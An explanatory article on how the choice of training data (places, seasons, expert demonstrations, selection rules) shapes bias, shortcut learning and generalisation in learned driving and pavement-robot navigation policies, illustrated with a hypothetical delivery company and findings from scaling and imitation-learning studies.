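# How data collection affects bias and generalisation in driving and navigation policies

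## How driving and navigation policies are learned, and what bias means

A driving or navigation policy is a function that maps a vehicle or robot's observations to its next action. The observations may be camera images, laser range readings or the machine's own speed. The actions may be steering and throttle commands, or a short path that a simpler controller follows. Engineers once wrote these functions by hand, but increasingly they fit them to data, either recordings of somebody driving well or experience the machine gathers itself. The choice of data source matters because a policy tends to work in the kinds of places and situations the data contains and to fail, sometimes in odd ways, elsewhere.

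*From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a study of small robots that deliver food along pavements, describes trips of a couple of miles and notes that pavement layouts vary between cities and even between neighbourhoods. Suppose a company collects all the data for such a robot in one district, Newtown, where the pavements are wide, a red cycle lane runs along every kerb and most people on foot are office workers. It then sends the robot to Oldtown, which has narrow pavements, badly parked scooters, two primary schools and no cycle lanes. These districts are invented, but models do struggle with pavement navigation. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a simulated test, the best model failed 0.68 times per 100 metres, or about 22 times over a two-mile delivery at that rate. The amount of training data from urban pavements affected performance in the test more than any other factor.

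### Copying an expert

The company's simplest option is behaviour cloning: training a policy to predict the expert's action from the observation. The expert is whoever or whatever the policy is meant to copy, here a human operator who steers the robot remotely. A demonstration is a recording of the observations together with the actions the expert took. Cut into moments, the demonstrations give $N$ pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an action $a_i$, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ that make the total mismatch smallest:

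$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreeing with the expert, such as the absolute difference between the policy's steering angle and the expert's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, use this loss but add a command such as "take the next left" to the policy's input, because several actions can be correct for the same view of a junction. Apart from that input, the method is ordinary supervised learning. Imitation is still the usual method, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call it the dominant source of supervision in the driving systems they survey.

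Most of what follows about bias is already in that sum. Group the pairs by situation, with $n_k$ pairs from situation $k$ and an average penalty of $\bar\ell_k(\theta)$ on them, and it becomes

$$\sum_k n_k\,\bar\ell_k(\theta)$$

so the number of pairs acts as a weight. An hour of empty pavement outweighs ten seconds of a child stepping out from behind a van by 360 to one, and no other term corrects for that. The counts can also be hard to control. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, collected 448 short recordings in a driving simulator, using quotas to balance left turns, right turns and straight runs. Yet 89 per cent of the five-frame windows used in training showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of driving up to the junction and away from it. The error on right turns stayed at about twice the error on straight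 road.

The weights would matter less with ideal data. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning recovers the expert's policy when unlimited data covers every situation and all the relevant variables are observed. Real datasets are finite and have gaps, so a policy fits the common situations first and handles the others less well.

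Learned road-following of this kind goes back to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained a small network on 1,200 simulated road images, and it then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through campus woodland at half a metre per second. Pomerleau later wrote in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network handled sharp bends poorly when the simulated roads curved less than the real one. Pomerleau then switched to training on live video while a person drove. Because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, these recordings contained no examples of steering back from the edge, so the network could not learn from them how to recover if it drifted there. Pomerleau addressed this by shifting each camera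 image sideways in software to make 14 extra views from off-centre positions, and correcting the steering direction for each.

### Learning from the agent's own behaviour

Reinforcement learning does without the expert. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward $r_t$ at each step (say, a little for every metre towards the customer and a large penalty for a collision), and adjusts its policy to raise the expected total:

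$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

The subscript on the expectation shows that the average is over experience the policy itself produces, whereas the behaviour cloning loss averages over a fixed set of recordings. The policy's own experience can still be biased. A robot that gets stuck a few times in narrow passages may start avoiding them, and then gather almost no more data about them. Codevilla and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically requires either millions of trial-and-error runs in the target environment or a faithful simulation, and few councils would allow such runs on a pavement. Guan and colleagues see reinforcement learning mainly as a supplement to imitation, useful for teaching a policy to interact with traffic and recover from its own mistakes.

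A cloned policy also affects its own observations once it is driving, which makes collecting data for it harder than for an image classifier. A classifier's mistake has no effect on the next photograph, but a robot that steers ten centimetres too far left then sees the pavement from ten centimetres further left, where perhaps no operator ever drove. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the problem formally: most statistical learning methods assume independent examples from one fixed distribution, but a policy's predictions affect what it observes next. Small errors can then compound. So even a perfectly representative sample of expert driving does not represent what the policy will encounter, which nobody can know exactly until the policy exists.

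### What the collector decides

The delivery company makes at least five decisions, whether or not it thinks of them as decisions.

1. Place: Newtown alone, or a few streets in each of twenty districts.
2. Driver: one skilled operator, many operators with different habits, a program, or the policy itself.
3. Situation: which hours and weather, how crowded, and whether anyone stages awkward encounters on purpose.
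4. Selection rule: which recordings from the pool (everything available) go into the training set.
5. Test set: where and how the company checks the result, which largely determines whether it notices a mistake in the other four.

Selection rules come in two kinds. In targeted collection, people or fixed rules specify the kinds of situation to gather, as with Kieto's quotas for turns or a request for fifty passes around a parked scooter. In active collection, the current model's outputs determine what to gather or keep next. For example, the company runs its half-trained policy over the pool and keeps the clips on which the policy is least certain. Many schemes mix the two. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data*, propose scoring each scenario by its physical risk, the model's uncertainty about it and its distance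 from the existing training data. Only the uncertainty score necessarily depends on the current model, and it goes out of date as the model improves, so a clip that was informative in March may add nothing to its training in June.

Each kind of rule can miss things. If the Newtown policy is confidently wrong about scooters, a rule based on uncertainty will miss them. A targeted rule would include them only if someone had put them on the list.

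### Four meanings of bias

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) defines bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, so the same system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Its example is a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh, which may show no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but substantial bias relative to the United States, where its makers intend to sell it. The Newtown robot is in the same position. But people use the word "bias" for at least four different faults in such a robot, and fixing one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

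Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the situations collected and those the agent will meet. If narrow pavement makes up one per cent of the Newtown pairs and 40 per cent of an Oldtown delivery, the training sum gives it a fortieth of the weight it should have. The robot then hesitates or scrapes along walls on narrow pavements, and the obvious fix is to add recordings from narrow streets. Sampling bias can also be deliberate and useful. A company may well get a better robot by filling a third of its training set with blocked pavements, even though the robot will meet them less often than that.

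A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the expert's action in the data without being the reason for it. Newtown's operators keep a steady distance from the kerb, so the red cycle lane always appears in the same part of the image, and a policy can match the operators almost perfectly by keeping the lane there. Oldtown has no cycle lane to follow. More hours of Newtown data would not help, because the pattern holds in all of them. The company needs data from streets where the lane is absent or on the other side. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reports that ALVINN had the same fault after training in one direction along a dirt road with a ditch on its right edge. The network had learned to steer largely by the ditch, so it drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other.

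The misleading pattern may also come from the expert's own actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a policy that can see the dashboard and learns to brake when the brake light is on, although the expert's braking is what turns on the light. The stopped-car problem, in which a policy learns that a stationary car stays stationary, is similar. De Haan and colleagues treat such cases as mistakes about cause and effect, and try to identify by experiment which inputs the expert responds to. Spencer and colleagues disagree. They found no hidden common cause in the set-ups they examined, because every variable was observed. They instead blame limited data or a model that is too simple, made worse by feedback between actions and observations. Their remedy uses a simulator to estimate which situations the policy will bring about, and corrects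 the training for them. Under either explanation, a policy with low error on recorded driving may still have the fault.

In the third, statistical sense, bias means that an estimate of average error is systematically too high or too low. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 clips of the robot's own runs, and an operator has to label each by hand with the right action. The policy's average error is 0.1 on 900 easy clips and 0.5 on 100 hard ones, so the true average is 0.14. An active learning rule picks 100 clips for labelling, 80 of them hard. The average error on those 100 is 0.42, three times the true average, although the policy has not changed. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that a model trained on such a selection also minimises the wrong quantity. Removing the bias helped simple models such as linear regression, but for neural networks it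 could be useless or even harmful. One reason, given in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), is that overfitting makes the error on training data look too low while selecting difficult examples makes it look too high, so the two effects can partly cancel.

Last, bias can mean unequal performance across people or places. Researchers at King's College London tested eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 images and found average accuracy almost 20 per cent higher for adults than for children, and 7.5 per cent higher for light-skinned than for darker-skinned pedestrians. The Next Web (2023), which reported the study, attributed the gaps to unrepresentative training data. Children also take up less of the image, which probably contributes to the age gap. An average can hide a gap of this size. If two in a hundred Newtown pedestrians are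 children and the robot misses an extra fifth of them, its overall detection rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points, too little to notice until the robot operates near a school in Oldtown. A representative sample of Newtown would not help, since it would contain just as few children. The company may have to over-sample children, accepting sampling bias by one standard to meet another, which *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* explicitly allows.

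### Going somewhere new, and testing there

The move to Oldtown is a case of covariate shift, which Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues define in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* as a change in only the distribution of the inputs. Narrow pavements become common, so $p(o)$ changes, but the right way to drive along one does not, so $p(a\mid o)$ stays the same. The robot's own steering errors also cause covariate shift, even within Newtown. If Oldtown forbids robots to overtake pedestrians, however, $p(a\mid o)$ itself changes, because the same view now calls for a different action. More data from Newtown will not reveal this change.

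Generalisation means performing well in places or conditions absent from the training data. A policy is used zero-shot in a new place when it has had no training data from there. Kieto's policy was trained in two simulated towns and also drove zero-shot in a third. This is modest evidence of generalisation, because Kieto observed the driving without measuring it, there was no other traffic, and the policy received lane-centre points from the simulator's map, so it did not have to find the lanes itself. The validation data did not test driving in new places either, since it came from the last 30 per cent of each recording's windows in each direction of steering. It tested new moments on familiar routes, much as if the delivery company trained on Newtown's mornings and tested on its afternoons.

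How the company tests a policy matters as much as where it tests it. An open-loop test compares the policy's outputs with recorded actions, without letting it drive. A closed-loop test lets the policy drive and scores the results. The two tests can rank policies in opposite orders. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, between a policy that received the car's past positions and one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out expert actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, its distance score was little more than half the other policy's, and it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spread around those collision figures is wide, but distance and human interventions also favoured the policy without the history.

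Closed-loop testing is not a complete solution, because simulators differ from real streets, their results vary from run to run, and they need far more computing than a comparison with recordings. The company could avoid the mismatch with real streets by testing in Oldtown itself, but then the robot would make its mistakes among real pedestrians.

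## Choosing where to collect: more places or more hours

Suppose the delivery company can afford 40 hours of an operator's time. It could spend all of them in Newtown, or two in each of twenty districts. More hours in Newtown would mostly capture the same pavements with different pedestrians and light. New districts would add new pavements, some without the red cycle lane. But each district costs money to set up, since the company needs a robot there, a permit and somebody to recover the robot if it tips over. The choice therefore depends on how much the extra variety improves the policy.

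### Twenty-one policies, four unfamiliar towns

Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, measured this on pavement robots much like the company's. Their recordings came from FrodoBots, a platform where members of the public steer real robots over the internet as a game. Each robot stays close to its base, so the recordings fall into clusters. The researchers treated two recordings as the same location if they came within 100 metres of each other, directly or through a chain of other recordings. After discarding stretches where a robot stood still or a sensor dropped out, they had 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries. Their project page lists suburbs, parks, campuses and rural areas as well as city streets.

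Their main policy was plain behaviour cloning. It took the latest camera image and the distance and direction to a goal, and output one second of speed and turning commands. With the ordinary loss, such policies learned to drive straight ahead unless they were about to hit something, because most of the data was straight driving. Suomela and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on each example by

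$$w=1+9\,|\omega|$$

where $|\omega|$ is the sharpest turning command in that second, as a fraction of the maximum. The sharpest turns then counted ten times as much as straight driving. More places would probably not have solved this problem, since people drive mostly straight in every country.

The test routes were in Wuhan (China), Kisumu (Kenya), Port Louis (Mauritius) and Selebi-Phikwe (Botswana), and the main training set contained no data from within 95 kilometres of them. Each route was 250 to 400 metres long, divided into segments of 30 to 90 metres. A person took over when the robot got stuck, strayed too far to recover or put somebody at risk. Together, the experiments covered 125 kilometres of closed-loop driving in 120 hours.

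The first experiment compared a zero-shot policy with one that also had local data and with policies that had nothing else:

| Policy | Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Metres to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 |
| Combined | The same, plus 25 hours from each test town | 0.67 | 123 |
| Local only | 25 hours from the town in question | 1.86 | 39 |

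The zero-shot policy needed less than half as many interventions as the local ones, although in three of the four towns the local data included the test route. The local policies had more or less memorised that route, and tended to ignore the goal and repeat the drive from their training data. This worked in Kisumu, where the route never visits the same spot twice. But in Wuhan the robot passes one central spot several times with different goals, and the local policy often took the wrong path. Part of the gap comes from the local policy in Selebi-Phikwe, which only drove straight and failed every segment, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

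Suomela and colleagues conclude that sufficiently diverse data can largely remove the need for demonstrations from the place of deployment. The similar success rates of the zero-shot and combined policies support this conclusion. However, the local recordings, though under 3 per cent of the combined policy's training data, cut interventions by 22 per cent and nearly doubled the distance to the first failure. Some of that gain must come from having seen the test routes, but a company moving into Oldtown would still be unwise to skip local recording altogether.

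In the main experiment, the researchers trained 21 policies on subsets of the data, varying the number of locations and the hours from each location separately. Adding hours from a fixed set of locations made a negligible difference, and seemed to bring no further benefit after two hours per location. Adding locations helped whether or not the total hours increased, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off at 64 locations.

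The exception was training on eight locations, where success dipped because the policies got stuck spinning in circles in Kisumu. Suomela and colleagues suspect that data quality varied between locations. The spinning went away with larger training sets, even though they included the same eight locations, presumably because the other recordings outweighed whatever had caused it. A company that adds districts a few at a time could easily see such a dip and might wrongly conclude that variety does not help.

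In this experiment, the extra hours at each location were repeats of roughly the same route, by different players at different times, so the result is that the twentieth pass along a route adds little. An hour on unexplored streets in the same district might help much more, but the experiment did not test that. A new location also usually brought a different robot, and some of the robots had faulty compasses, so variety in the hardware may account for part of the benefit of adding locations.

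### What the power law implies

Suomela and colleagues then fitted a curve to the failure rate $F$, the share of segments a policy failed, against the number of locations $n$. With the total fixed at 128 hours, they got

$$F(n)=\beta\,n^{-0.229}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Multiplying the number of locations by $k$ therefore multiplies failures by $k^{-0.229}$. Doubling the locations gives $2^{-0.229}\approx0.85$, or about 15 per cent fewer failures. Halving the failures requires $k^{-0.229}=\tfrac12$, so $k=2^{1/0.229}\approx21$. Starting from 64 locations, that means more than 1,300.

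For the delivery company, collecting in more places is a good use of an early budget, but it will not make the robot reliable by itself. If the curve held down to a single district, spreading the 40 hours over twenty districts would roughly halve the failures with no increase in operator time. The next halving would take about 390 more districts. At 0.86 interventions per 100 metres, a two-mile delivery needs about 28 interventions. If interventions fell at the same rate as failed segments, getting down to one per delivery would take around two million times as many locations.

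Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with place. The zero-shot policy failed most often by leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn at a junction or not turning round when the goal changed. The researchers suspect this happened because the compass readings in the training data were noisy and the policy cannot plan ahead.

The exponent is uncertain. Each policy attempted 30 segments three times, and with 90 attempts, a success rate near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ten percentage points. Doubling the number of locations would lower a 50 per cent failure rate by only seven points, so no single pair of policies can confirm the law, and the evidence for it is the trend across many. Because the subsets were nested, that trend also depends on the order in which locations were added. Suomela and colleagues acknowledge that four test sites are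 few and would like ten times as many. Their policies had no map or memory, which limited the tests to short routes, and it is unknown whether the law holds for kilometre-long trips with dead ends.

### A weaker case from driving data

For cars, the strongest claim about geography comes from Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*. Jaiswal did not train a policy. The model predicts how a traffic scene will develop, from the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users, without any camera images. It turns the first 30 time steps of a scene into a list of numbers (a latent code) and uses that to predict the code for the next 20 steps. Its "surprise score" is the mean squared error of the prediction:

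$$s=\frac1d\,\lVert z_{\text{pred}}-z_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the code. One version of the model trained on 63,000 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Another trained on 63,000 scenes drawn from nuPlan and a second dataset, Argoverse 2, which Jaiswal describes as coming from Miami and Austin. On about 25,000 held-out Argoverse scenes, the nuPlan model had an average surprise of 0.273 and the mixed model 0.228, which is 16.5 per cent lower. Jaiswal attributes the difference to geographic diversity.

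The obvious alternative explanation is that the mixed model was trained on data from the test cities. Its training set was drawn at random from a pool of about 63,000 nuPlan scenes and 200,000 Argoverse scenes, so about three quarters of it (some 48,000 scenes) came from Argoverse, the dataset used for the test. Those scenes shared the test's cities, sensors and processing, none of which were in the nuPlan model's training data. For the delivery company, the experiment shows that data from Oldtown helps in Oldtown. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) similarly argues that overlap between training and test areas inflates driving policies' scores. The label "single geography" is also odd for nuPlan, which covers four cities in two countries.

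Jaiswal also trained a model on only the 200,000 Argoverse scenes. It scored 0.264, worse than the mixed model, although familiarity should have favoured it. But training became unstable after about 30 passes through the data. Jaiswal ran it only once, without tuning, and advises against treating the result as robust.

The surprise scores in all of these comparisons lack a common unit, because each model learns its own latent code and the score measures errors in that code. If the mixed model's codes lay 9 per cent closer together, its squared errors would be about 16 per cent smaller ($0.914^2\approx0.835$). That would account for the whole reported improvement even if the model predicted traffic no better. In the extreme case, a model that gave every scene the same code would have no prediction error at all. Nothing indicates that this happened to Jaiswal's models, but the scores alone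 are not enough to rule it out. A better experiment would train on equal numbers of scenes from one, two and four cities, test in a city that none of the training sets included, and measure the errors in metres.

### What the large driving studies vary

Companies have published much larger studies of how driving models improve with more data. These studies generally vary the amount of data but do not examine the effect of where it comes from.

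In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models using a dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They varied computing power, the number of training examples and model size, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters. As computing power increased, prediction error fell as a power law towards a floor, and so did the number of failures when the models drove in simulation. The researchers could not say whether the floor comes from the inherent unpredictability of traffic or from something about their data, and they list the geographic mix among the things still to investigate. One of their leading possible explanations is that many training examples overlap, because they were cut every 1.5 seconds from the same 30-second clips. If so, this would be similar to the repeated route in the pavement data.

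Baniodeh and colleagues also found that ten miles of observing other vehicles, a cheaper source of data, was worth two to three miles of demonstration. They suggest that such observations might help a model reach new areas without a large collection effort. Their results don't yet show this, because Waymo's own cars collected all the observations on roads where they already drove.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used recordings from more than ten countries and kept the test areas geographically separate from the training areas, so their results measure generalisation to new roads. The training sets ran from 16 to 8,192 hours, each containing the smaller ones. But places and hours presumably grew together, and the researchers held the mix of road types and conditions constant, so the results cannot separate the effect of more places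 from that of more hours. Returns diminished steeply. They estimate that beyond 8,192 hours, a further 1 per cent cut in open-loop error would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5 per cent cut about 273,000. A larger network matched the smaller one's best error with only about 3,000 hours, so some of the diminishing returns came from the smaller network's limited capacity to use more data.

Closed-loop results often level off with much less data than open-loop results. When Naumann and colleagues tested their policies in two quiet motorway scenarios in a simulator, performance stopped improving at 256 hours of training data, with about a kilometre between failures. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using up to four million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. Open-loop error fell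 by roughly 12 per cent with each doubling of the data. Closed-loop scores did not follow a scaling law, and gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng, Yang and colleagues varied the amount of data and the mix of driving situations, but not the number of cities.

More recent work has the same gap. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the number of scenes, and the closed-loop performance of policies trained by behaviour cloning levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. The policies also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. The policies seem to have partly used the other cars as a guide to where to go.

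These plateaus would appear if repeated hours lose their value before new places do, but also if behaviour cloning had reached its limits or the simulator were the problem. Waymo's results did not flatten in the same way, but its models grew along with the data. Research on robot arms supports the first explanation more directly. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a paper on driving models, reports that Lin and colleagues found that adding environments and objects improved learned manipulation roughly as a power law. Driving companies still expand one city at a time. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes the usual procedure as gathering new demonstrations in the target city and fine-tuning on them, because a policy trained in one city can become unreliable in another. Returns may also differ between cities, which matters for MOSAIC, the selection method in *Scaling-Aware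 Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

### When merging places backfires

The number of places is only a rough measure of variety. Khanna (2024), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, trained simulated agents to find objects indoors and tested them zero-shot in realistic scenes. Agents trained in 122 carefully made interiors succeeded 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for agents trained in about a hundred times as many computer-generated interiors. The delivery company would probably also gain less than it expected from collecting data in twenty near-identical business parks.

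Merging data from different places can even create a new spurious correlation. Suppose Newtown's operators overtake pedestrians because the pavements are wide, and Oldtown's operators wait behind them because the pavements are narrow. A policy trained on both districts should learn to use pavement width. But it could do equally well on the training data by checking for the red cycle lane found only in Newtown, which in effect identifies the dataset. It would then wait behind a slow walker on a wide pavement without a cycle lane, even though it had room to overtake.

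Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this fault in robot arms. They examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings that many laboratories gathered separately. Each of its component datasets has little variety and looks very different from the others. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the collection instead picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs in only one of the component datasets.

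Their analysis shows how strong the false link can be. Take two datasets of equal size that share no values of either factor, the one that matters (pavement width, say) or the one that does not (the colour of the surface). Suppose also that the two factors are unrelated within each dataset. The normalised mutual information between them, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when either one gives away the other, is then

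$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of both factors in both datasets, in bits. If each district has one width and one colour, $C=0$ and $\bar I=1$, so colour is a perfect guide to width. If each has four equally common widths and four equally common colours, each of the four terms is two bits, $C=8$ and $\bar I$ drops to a third. Shared values weaken the link further, as when Oldtown has some wide pavements too, but they have to be reasonably common. One wide pavement in a hundred would leave the shortcut almost intact.

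Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained policy for a real robot arm on demonstrations of one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second position. When they swapped the pairings, the policy succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, and it often reached for the object that had been paired with that camera position in training. After they added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both positions, the policy stopped choosing objects by camera position and success rose to 75 per cent. Generating artificial images of each original scene from the other camera position also raised success, to 55 per cent.

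In one of their simulated experiments, adding variety reduced success on new pairings of camera position and task to zero. The researchers had increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but given every task its own position, so the position alone identified the task. These were small experiments on table-top tasks, and the percentages will not carry over to pavements, but the same problem should arise wherever a company gives each district its own camera, operators and kind of errand. The data that Suomela and colleagues used was probably less exposed to it, since the robots were all of one type and players from anywhere could drive them.

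The delivery company could link the data from its districts in the same way by recording some of the same encounters in every district, such as passing a parked scooter on both wide and narrow pavements. It should also mount the camera at the same height on every robot, unless it varies the height within each district.

### Winter as a place

Newtown on a December afternoon may look more like another district on camera than like Newtown in June. A change of season or time of day is mostly covariate shift, like a move to a new district, so a collector can treat seasons much like places.

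In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), Hawke, Shen and colleagues at the British company Wayve trained driving policies on about 30 hours of demonstrations from one European city and tested them on two routes there, each about a kilometre long. They collected the training data in winter and ran the tests in spring, three months after collection ended. The policies whose perception was trained only on the driving data drove about as well as the main model in shade, but badly in bright sunlight.

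The main model's vision network had already trained on several large, varied image datasets, and the team froze it while the model learned to drive. The model averaged 222 metres between interventions, compared with 30 metres for one that learned everything from the driving data and 26 metres for one whose vision network had the same image training but could change while learning to drive. The varied image data therefore seems to have partly made up for the missing seasons, as long as 30 hours of winter driving could not overwrite what the network had learned from it. The weaker models drove less than a kilometre each, so the exact figures mean little.

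The same study shows how easily the effect of hours can be confused with the effect of season. Hawke and colleagues also trained the main model on less data, and the distance between interventions fell from 222 metres with all of the data to 154 with three quarters, 67 with half and 44 with a quarter. They made the cuts by discarding the most recent recordings, so the smaller training sets were also further in time from the spring tests, and the drop may not be due to fewer hours alone. Removing random days from the whole six months would have separated the two effects better.

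Later studies do not settle how much seasonal coverage helps. In the data of Naumann and colleagues, 84 per cent of the driving took place in daylight, 9 per cent at night and 5 per cent on snow or ice. Every training set kept roughly those shares, so the smallest had about 48 minutes of snow and ice and the largest about 410 hours. This design is right for measuring the effect of volume, but it cannot show whether an extra hour on snow helps more than an extra hour in dry daylight. The repeats in the pavement data covered different dates and times of day and added little after two hours, but nobody varied the season on purpose, so this is weak evidence about the value of winter data.

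The company should at least avoid recording Newtown only in winter and Oldtown only in summer, because the policy could then treat wet, dark pavement as a sign of Newtown, repeating the kind of mistake it made with the cycle lane. With 40 operator hours and twenty districts, it could record for an hour in each district in summer and another in winter. An hour per visit may be too short, but that would cost the company less to discover than a lack of snow in the training data.

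## Recording expert demonstrations

Once the delivery company has chosen its districts, operators have to drive the robot through them. Recording ordinary deliveries is cheapest, since the operators are working anyway, but ordinary driving is repetitive. Codevilla and colleagues describe it as a few simple behaviours plus a long tail of reactions to rare events. They warn that a policy can get worse with more recordings if the variety in the data grows more slowly than the amount of routine driving.

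Suppose each hour of driving in Newtown contains 50 minutes of driving straight, nine minutes of waiting and one minute of everything else. Recording ten hours helps by providing ten minutes of everything else, but those minutes still carry only a sixtieth of the weight in the loss. The policy also gets ten times as much evidence for any rule that happens to fit driving straight and waiting, including wrong rules.

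### The stopped-car problem

The best-known wrong rule that a policy can learn from recordings of waiting is to stay still whenever its speed is zero. Suppose the robot stands at a red light for 30 seconds while the company records ten frames a second. The operator does nothing in the first 299 of the 300 stationary frames. In the last one, the light has changed and the operator applies the throttle. A policy that follows the wrong rule therefore matches the operator in 99.7 per cent of these frames without using the light.

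The training loss hardly penalises this rule. If the operator starts with a throttle of 0.5, missing the start adds only $0.5/300\approx0.0017$ to the average penalty per stationary frame. Recording more stops would not change this ratio, because waiting frames would increase in proportion to starts. On the road, however, a robot that follows the rule cannot start again after stopping, because its speed is still zero in the next frame, so it stays where it is until someone intervenes.

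Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem in 2019, after studying it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their expert was a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed to about 15 km/h in turns, and never changed lanes or overtook. They recorded more than 400 hours in one simulated town and kept 100 after removing duplicates and simulator failures. The town has only 2.9 kilometres of road, which a car at 35 km/h could cover in five minutes, so most of those hours were spent on roads the expert had already driven.

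To test the policies, they built a benchmark called NoCrash, with 25 routes at each of three traffic levels. A policy fails a route if it has a significant collision or runs out of time. After training on ten hours, their main policy had these success rates:

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

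Dense traffic lowered the policy's performance by 55 percentage points even in the town where it had trained, while the new town and weather lowered it by seven points when the roads were empty.

### When a hundred hours did worse than ten

Codevilla and colleagues also compared training sets of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions, especially in dense traffic and in new places or weather. With more data, a larger share of routes failed because the car stood still, with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. In the empty new town with new weather, the policy trained on ten hours succeeded on 91 per cent of routes, compared with 55 per cent for the one trained on 100 hours. Time-outs accounted for the drop, rising from 4 to 42 per cent, while collisions fell slightly.

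The policies' behaviour at traffic lights suggests that what they learned from the extra hours of data was specific to one town. In the training conditions, the share of lights crossed on red fell from 47 per cent with ten hours of data to 27 per cent with 100, but in the new town and weather it rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

The advantage of ten hours over 100 did not hold in every condition. In the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, the 100-hour policy did a little better (72 per cent against 66) and timed out less often. The advantage also depended on pre-training. The main policies started with a vision network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without pre-training, the 100-hour policies had the highest success rates, although these were still lower than the pre-trained policies achieved with less data. Perhaps the repetitive driving data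 gradually overwrote useful features learned from the photographs, as seems to have happened in Wayve's experiments with winter data. Failures from standing still increased with more data whether or not the network was pre-trained, so that finding is firmer than the advantage of ten hours.

Chance affects all these comparisons. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. Success could vary by up to 42 per cent. Pre-training reduced the variation to 4 per cent on empty roads, but only to 38 per cent in dense traffic. Of two policies trained with different seeds, one tended to run into the back of other cars, while the other often stopped for no reason. The jump in time-outs from 4 to 42 per cent is an average over three runs of the benchmark, apparently with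 only one trained policy for each amount of data, so part of it may be due to chance. Similarly, a company that adds a month of recordings, retrains once and sees an improvement can't be sure that the new data caused it. Training several policies on each dataset and comparing the averages would make the comparison more reliable.

Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that unbalanced recordings made the policy react better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the data. They give no figures, but a Newtown robot trained among grey hire scooters could plausibly react late to a yellow one.

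### Getting the car to start again

Codevilla and colleagues tried to solve the stopped-car problem by training the network to estimate the car's current speed from the camera image while it learned to drive. Both tasks used the same visual features, so the network had to learn cues such as free space ahead or the colour of the light, and could rely less on the speedometer. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic.

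The remedy makes better cues available, but the shortcut remains just as accurate on the recordings. The policy still receives the speed reading, and the expert still almost always stays still when that reading is zero. The 100-hour policy that timed out on 42 per cent of routes was trained with this second task.

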